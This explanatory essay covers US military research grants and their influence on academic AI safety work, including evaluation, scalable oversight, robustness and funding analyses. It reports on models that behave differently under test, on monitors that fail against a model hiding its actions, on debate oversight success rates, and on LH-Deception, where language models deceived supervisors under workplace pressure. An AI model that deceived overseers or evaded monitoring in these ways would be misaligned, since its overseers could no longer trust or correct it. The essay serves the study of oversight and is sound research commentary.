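DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which is closer to immediate use, develops benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Deane-Peter Baker of UNSW Canberra leads the project that Arizona State University joined. ASIMOV and AFOSR's topic depend on each other to some extent, since a benchmark has to assume some account of ethical behaviour, which AFOSR wants its grantees to supply.

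### ONR's topic on generative AI

ONR's fiscal 2026 topic, "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI", concerns models that produce text or images. Evaluators can score an image classifier by comparing its labels with correct ones, but an essay or a plan rarely has a single correct version. A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Companies therefore rely heavily on human raters, whose judgements are subjective, and ONR notes that only a handful of firms can afford enough of them.

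The office wants methods that can quickly evaluate any trained model and then monitor it for undesirable behaviour. It names five properties to measure and calls its definitions tentative. An example would help in judging them. An engineer asks a model whether a certain coating protects steel in sea water, and the model answers "yes" in a fluent and correct response but cites a journal article that does not exist.

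- **Reliability** is the accuracy of answers, compared with the truth where it is available. The score here depends on what the evaluator counts. The answer gets full marks if only the "yes" matters, half marks if the claim and the citation count equally, and none if every statement has to be true.
- **Robustness** is consistency, for example when the user rewords the question. A model that invents the same article ten times out of ten is perfectly robust in this sense. That differs from robustness in the earlier grants, which required the output to stay correct. If the model invents a new article each time, it fails, and the inconsistency gives the engineer a useful warning.
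- **Trustworthiness** means that answers do not mislead. The example clearly fails, since the engineer will believe that somebody tested the coating. ONR suggests that misleading answers may point to hidden bias or tampering, but a model can invent a citation without either, simply because its training rewards likely-looking text.
- **Expertise** is the range of solutions a model can offer. The model may do well here if it can also suggest five other coatings, and an evaluator who doesn't check the references may take the false one as a further sign of expertise.
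- **Helpfulness** includes offering steps towards a solution that the model cannot reach. A model that knew of no study but described how to test the coating would be more helpful than the one in the example, which sends the engineer to look for an article that isn't there.

One answer can pass some of these tests and fail others, so a single overall score would hide the failures. The evaluator also has to decide which failures matter most, based on how the answer will be used. An invented reference, for example, may do far more harm in a maintenance manual than in a brainstorming session.

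Rare failures are difficult to find by sampling. If a model invents a citation in 1% of its answers, independently each time, an evaluator who checks n answers has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of finding at least one invented citation. That chance is 63% for 100 answers and 95% for about 300. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the evaluator must check about 30,000 answers for the same 95% chance.

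This is a good reason to also track the model's internal activity, as ONR suggests. Researchers would look for patterns that accompany invented facts or evasive answers. The office compares this to medicine, where doctors can detect many brain disorders with tests even though nobody fully understands the brain. But doctors can compare a patient with many healthy people, while evaluators have no agreed example of a healthy language model, and each new model's internal activity may be organised differently.

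A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a list of projects from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, includes one on "Hawthorne effects" in reasoning models. The term refers to people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. ONR's text mentions evasions and tampering but does not discuss a model that detects an evaluation. Continuous monitoring in ordinary use would help, provided the model could not detect when the monitor was on.

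The Army is also buying an applied tool for a similar purpose, separately from the three offices' grants. The tool is a prototype called GUARD, meant to detect unpredictable behaviour in autonomous systems, and it costs about $6.3 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's 'unpredictable behaviors' and safeguard autonomous systems*.

### Who can judge the judges?

ONR's topic raises a dilemma about how to evaluate generative models, which may soon produce solutions that people cannot understand. If people remain the judges, they may reject good solutions they don't understand and so hold back the models' development. If the models evaluate and monitor themselves, their errors may go unnoticed, and ONR warns of "an AI Frankenstein".

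One of the office's suggestions is to recruit thousands of human evaluators and combine their verdicts using methods from social choice theory, the mathematics of voting. If 101 people judge an answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a fluent falsehood fools most people, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Combining verdicts therefore improves accuracy when evaluators judge even slightly better than chance, but reduces it when they are systematically misled, as is likely with the hardest outputs.

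ONR also asks which evaluations people could hand over to AI systems, and how to train and monitor those systems. Alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems by people or weaker systems that could not do the work themselves. In one approach, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than finding the right answer. The engineer with the coating may be unable to assess the chemistry, but if a second model flags the cited article as nonexistent, the engineer can quickly check the journal's contents page.

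Joshua Engels and colleagues tested the limits of such methods in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured model strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, and estimated how often weaker models could successfully supervise one 400 points stronger. At that gap, the weaker player in chess would expect to score about one point in eleven games. The estimated success rate for oversight was about 52% in a debate game and less than 14% in three others, one of which involved finding a backdoor in computer code. Debate helps a good deal, but a supervisor that fails almost half the time is a weak safeguard for a weapon or a ship.

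Researchers working on scalable oversight often assume that the stronger model may be trying to deceive its supervisor, so their methods have to work even if the model tries to defeat them. ONR, whereas, is concerned mainly with unreliable models and outside tampering, and it gives equal weight to the danger that human judges will be too restrictive. A monitor that catches unintentional mistakes could satisfy much of ONR's topic and still fail against a model that hides what it is doing.

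### Two topics out of 22

AFOSR's ethics topic and ONR's evaluation topic are the only two of the call's 22 that chiefly concern the trustworthiness of AI. Three other AI topics aim at greater capability. ARO wants machine learning systems that can share information across different kinds of sensors and models, and ONR has one topic on brain-inspired models for robots and another on machines that acquire physical skills. Some of this work may also make systems more dependable, since ARO, for instance, includes robustness to attack among the properties that shared data should have. But neither verification nor adversarial attacks appears in any of the round's titles.

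One full-sized grant on each of the two trustworthiness topics would cost $15 million in total over five years, a tenth of the money awarded in the round. It is unclear whether the offices spent that much, or funded either topic at all. Newsroom America reports the number of winning teams but not their names or topics.

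## How far the grants shaped academic AI safety research

The 2026 grants have barely begun, but the earlier ones have had time to influence the academic literature. Influence can mean that the military funded a paper, steered a field toward certain questions, or caused work that would not otherwise exist.

Payment is the easiest to check, because researchers usually name their funders in an acknowledgement. Showing that grants steered research would require evidence that researchers changed direction, for example from comparing teams that won grants with teams that narrowly lost. The 54 teams whose full proposals failed in the 2026 MURI round would make a good comparison group. Causation is harder still to show, because nobody can directly observe what other funders would have done without military funding. Similar work that appeared at the same time with other money offers a clue.

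### Who paid for research on adversarial attacks

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, counted the funders of adversarial machine learning papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack", and dropped those containing "generative adversarial", the name of an unrelated technique. They inspected the remaining 154 papers and kept the 91 that dealt with attacks on machine learning models or defences against them. All four authors coded the 16 papers the conference had singled out for distinction, and two coded each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion.

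Sixty papers had money from civilian government bodies, 32 from the military and 28 from industry. Nine had support from non-profits or other sources, and seven from academic fellowships. Two papers reported no outside funding, and eight didn't mention funding. The categories overlap. At least 11 papers had both civilian and military government money, since those two counts add up to 92 and only 81 papers named a funder.

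The military helped pay for about 35% of the papers, but its share of the cost is unknown. Albert and colleagues don't define "military". The category presumably includes DARPA and the services' own laboratories, and the published counts don't separate them from the three offices.

One of the 91 papers, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, acknowledges funding from DARPA, IARPA (the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services), the National Science Foundation, and Swiss and German public sources, as well as a gift from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. A coder would probably count it as military-funded, although it lists none of the three offices. The figure of 32 is therefore an upper limit on the number of papers in this sample that the three offices funded, unless they also supported some of the eight papers without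 funding information.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer and much larger count, covering 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The study doesn't separate military from civilian public money, or robustness from other topics, and it doesn't include NeurIPS. Its figures are lower bounds because they count only the funding that authors chose to acknowledge.

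Cook (2021) counted military links separately in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, but in research on games. He found 28 papers at two conferences over five years that had military funding or co-authors with military affiliations. He thought this was probably an underestimate because most of the papers did not state their funding.

### Tracing grants to alignment papers

AFOSR was already supporting some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in 2017. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deals with robots whose designers have specified the wrong goal. The robot treats its written goal as a clue to what the designer wanted, which makes it more cautious in situations the designer did not foresee. The acknowledgement lists AFOSR alongside Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the National Science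 Foundation and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Other papers on the same problem followed. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lists only AFOSR and Open Philanthropy as funders. AFOSR and an ONR young-investigator grant supported both *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022).

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyzes when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The paper had no military funding, but its backers were much the same as those of later work that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) helped fund. This suggests that AFOSR joined a line of research that philanthropists and the National Science Foundation were already funding.

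MURI grants have also supported research on language models. A 2023 paper on weaknesses in language models' safety training acknowledges the ARO grant for Jha's cyber-defence team, along with DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and computing from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), on automated safety testing, lists two ARO MURI grants and one from ONR. Its other backers include DARPA, the Air Force, Hyundai and Amazon Web Services.

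AFOSR and ONR both support Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The group's *LH-Deception* (2025) simulates a workplace in which one language model carries out 14 tasks, a second supervises it and a third looks for deception. Among the 11 models tested, those that deceived more often also lost more of the supervisor's trust. A gift from Amazon supported the project. The acknowledgement lists both military offices as supporting Li, along with the National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and a Sloan fellowship.

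*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) also lists Li's AFOSR young-investigator award, this time as support for the research itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The researchers proved conditions under which the trained model also ranks new pairs correctly, and found that the gap the model learns between preferred and rejected answers grows more slowly when the training data cover more concepts. The same award number can therefore indicate a close connection to one paper and a loose one to another.

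Some acknowledgements are even less specific. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), on how people give feedback to AI systems, lists the funders of three laboratories, including ONR, ARO, DARPA, Lockheed Martin, Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. It does not specify which of them paid for this project. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) has a shorter list, which includes ONR, the National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation.

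AFOSR's support is steadier in verification. Every year, researchers enter their tools in a competition to prove properties of a shared set of neural networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* list the same three AFOSR awards, along with funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The French research institute CEA-List and the software company MathWorks paid for the computing in 2025.

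Many safety papers list none of the three offices as funders. Redwood Research, a non-profit, funded *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) itself. *DOG-DPO* (2026), on safety training for language models, had support from the National Science Foundation, Amazon, NVIDIA and the non-profit Foresight Institute. DARPA and IARPA helped fund one researcher on *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), a study of language models' internal workings, but the paper does not list any of the three offices.

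These papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of alignment research the offices fund. But each one that names ONR, AFOSR or ARO also names at least one civilian funder.

### The argument that grants enlist researchers

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that the Department's grants draw academics into its military aims even when the research is basic. They started with 46,175 U.S. government funding calls and narrowed them to 7,187 documents from the Department, issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group these, then read a selection closely. Their argument has four premises:

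1. What funders pay for affects what researchers study and what their field comes to value.
2. The Department's calls for basic research tie it to military needs. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for instance, invites "blue sky" research but lists "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD" among its objectives. An Army call suggests that research on laser sensing could support artillery targeting.
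3. Applicants learn to describe their problems in the Department's terms, because this improves their chances, and so come to think in those terms.
4. The label "basic" lets researchers regard their work as unconnected to war and avoid the moral questions it raises.

If these claims are true, academics can serve military aims without meaning to. Widder and colleagues call this "enlistment" and conclude that grantees must face their part in American military power.

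The second premise has the best support, since officials state plainly in the calls what they want. Widder and colleagues also identify a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technology, point out a flaw and offer money to remove it. One of their examples is the 2020 topic that led to the Penn grant. In it, officials cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, then warned that tiny disturbances could easily defeat deep learning. On this reading, robustness research helps remove obstacles to military AI.

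*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) dates the discovery of adversarial inputs for neural networks to a 2014 paper, six years before the Army Research Office's topic, so the office did not create this flaw. A hospital or a car maker would also want to remove it.

The third premise is the weakest, because funding calls show what officials hoped for but not whether any researcher changed direction. An applicant could add a paragraph about the battlefield to her proposal and then do the mathematics she had already planned. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the awards themselves would deepen their work.

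Some of Widder and colleagues' evidence also suggests that academic research influenced the officials. Techniques tended to appear in calls for proposals shortly after they became prominent in academic research. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls barred it. Researchers elsewhere kept working on it, and by about 2020 officials treated its adoption as inevitable. Widder and colleagues accept that influence runs both ways, so they call the enlistment "mutual".

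This supports the reply that researchers help to write the topics. A programme officer who asks professors what is worth funding will hear partly what the field already wants to study. However, the professors most likely to advise the military are those already comfortable with its money, so they may not represent their colleagues' views.

Defenders of the grants can also point out that grantees publish openly, which lets critics and civilian engineers use the results. But open publication doesn't show who chose the research questions. For example, a researcher may publish all their work on making a target classifier robust without ever asking whether the military should use one.

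Another reply is that the research has civilian uses. In 2022, ONR selected Soheil Feizi and 31 others from 220 applicants for its young-investigator grants. Feizi received more than $500,000 over three years to study robustness to both natural changes and attacks. The University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Receives ONR Young Investigator Award to Advance Reliable AI* gives the example of a self-driving car in changing weather. The civilian benefit is real, but the same method could help a military vehicle, so Widder and colleagues can accept this reply without changing their conclusion.

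Albert and colleagues raise a related worry about values. Of the 88 papers in their sample with a statement on social impact, 62 treated robustness as good regardless of the system's purpose. That overlooks cases in which an attack protects people, such as altering a photograph to defeat face recognition. Albert and colleagues suggest that funding can drive a field's values, though they think it too simple to say that military money leads directly to offensive technology. Military money cannot be the whole explanation, because only 32 of the 91 papers had military funding, so at least 30 of the 62 had none.

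Accepting military funding does not prevent researchers from criticizing it. Sireesh Gururaja, who co-wrote the critical paper *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* with two others, thanks the military for partly funding his other work.

### Would other funders have paid?

Two early papers on certified robustness show how hard it is to credit one grant with a discovery. In 2017, Zico Kolter and Eric Wong published *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, supported by a DARPA award for young faculty. Another team independently developed a similar method at almost the same time, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Both methods trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while lowering a proven upper limit on its errors under attack.

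The other team proved that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could not push a two-layer network's error rate above 35%. Kolter and Wong's method gave a limit of 26% for a network of the same design. It also worked on deeper networks, giving a limit of 5.7% for one with four layers. Without DARPA's award, researchers would still have had certified networks in 2018, but probably weaker ones. If ARO or ONR had not funded its robustness teams a few years later, much the same ideas might also have arrived later or in a less developed form.

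Other funders have also supported this kind of research. Open Philanthropy supported Tramèr's work on adversarial attacks by 2020, the year of the Penn grant. Schmidt Sciences now funds projects on attacks against AI agents and on the formal verification of software. It argues that companies have weak incentives to pay for foundational safety research because the benefits are spread widely and may take a long time to appear. This argument for philanthropy also suggests that industry would not have replaced all of the military's money.

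Companies dominate some kinds of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with six leading American universities. From 2020 to March 2025, the companies' papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI drew more citations in total. However, papers about a famous company's models may be cited more than equally good university work. Companies that sell chatbots also have less reason to fund research on barrier functions, which can keep a drone from hitting a wall.

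The National Science Foundation is the most obvious substitute for military funding. It appears in most of the acknowledgements above, and civilian government bodies supported nearly twice as many of the 91 papers as the military did. But its budget is limited, so if the three offices had withdrawn, more robustness researchers would have competed for the same grants.

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which do their own research and sometimes fund research elsewhere, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The first opened in late 2023, so they could not have been an alternative to the MURI grants of 2020 and 2021.

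Military funding probably made the least difference to studies of language models, which philanthropists and technology companies also wanted. It more plausibly caused the larger team projects, because few other funders would have paid control engineers and biologists who study electric fish to work together for five years.

### Does robustness matter for alignment?

The answer also depends on whether research on robustness to small input changes counts as AI safety research. The argument for counting it is that an aligned system has to behave well on every input, including rare ones its developers never tested. If a slight rewording can undo a model's safety training, the training offers little protection. Alignment researchers have borrowed robustness methods for this reason. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, first proposed the project behind *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes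 Reliability*, in which contractors wrote examples designed to make a language model fail.

The counterargument is that a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal could still earn a robustness certificate. In *LH-Deception*, models deceived their supervisor when researchers introduced workplace pressures, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived in two weeks. GPT-4o's deception rate was 63.7%, compared with 29.3% on an existing test that used single exchanges. The two tests measure deception differently, so the longer setting may not explain the whole gap. Neither test involved small, hidden changes to the models' inputs, so a certificate for such changes would not have covered the deception in either one.

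Both sides can be right about different research. The certificates for image classifiers and malware detectors are of little use for judging a model's goals. Adversarial training and the search for rare failures are much more applicable, because they don't require the dangerous input to resemble a harmless one. ONR's 2026 topic on generative AI is even closer to alignment, since it covers misleading answers as well as inconsistent ones.

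The military's measured share of AI safety research depends on which papers count as safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) builds part of its collection of AI safety papers from a list of 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a number of individual authors. A collection made this way could include *Inverse Reward Design*, which AFOSR partly funded, but miss a proof about neural networks from an engineering department. Counting all robustness and verification papers as safety research would make the military's share look much larger.
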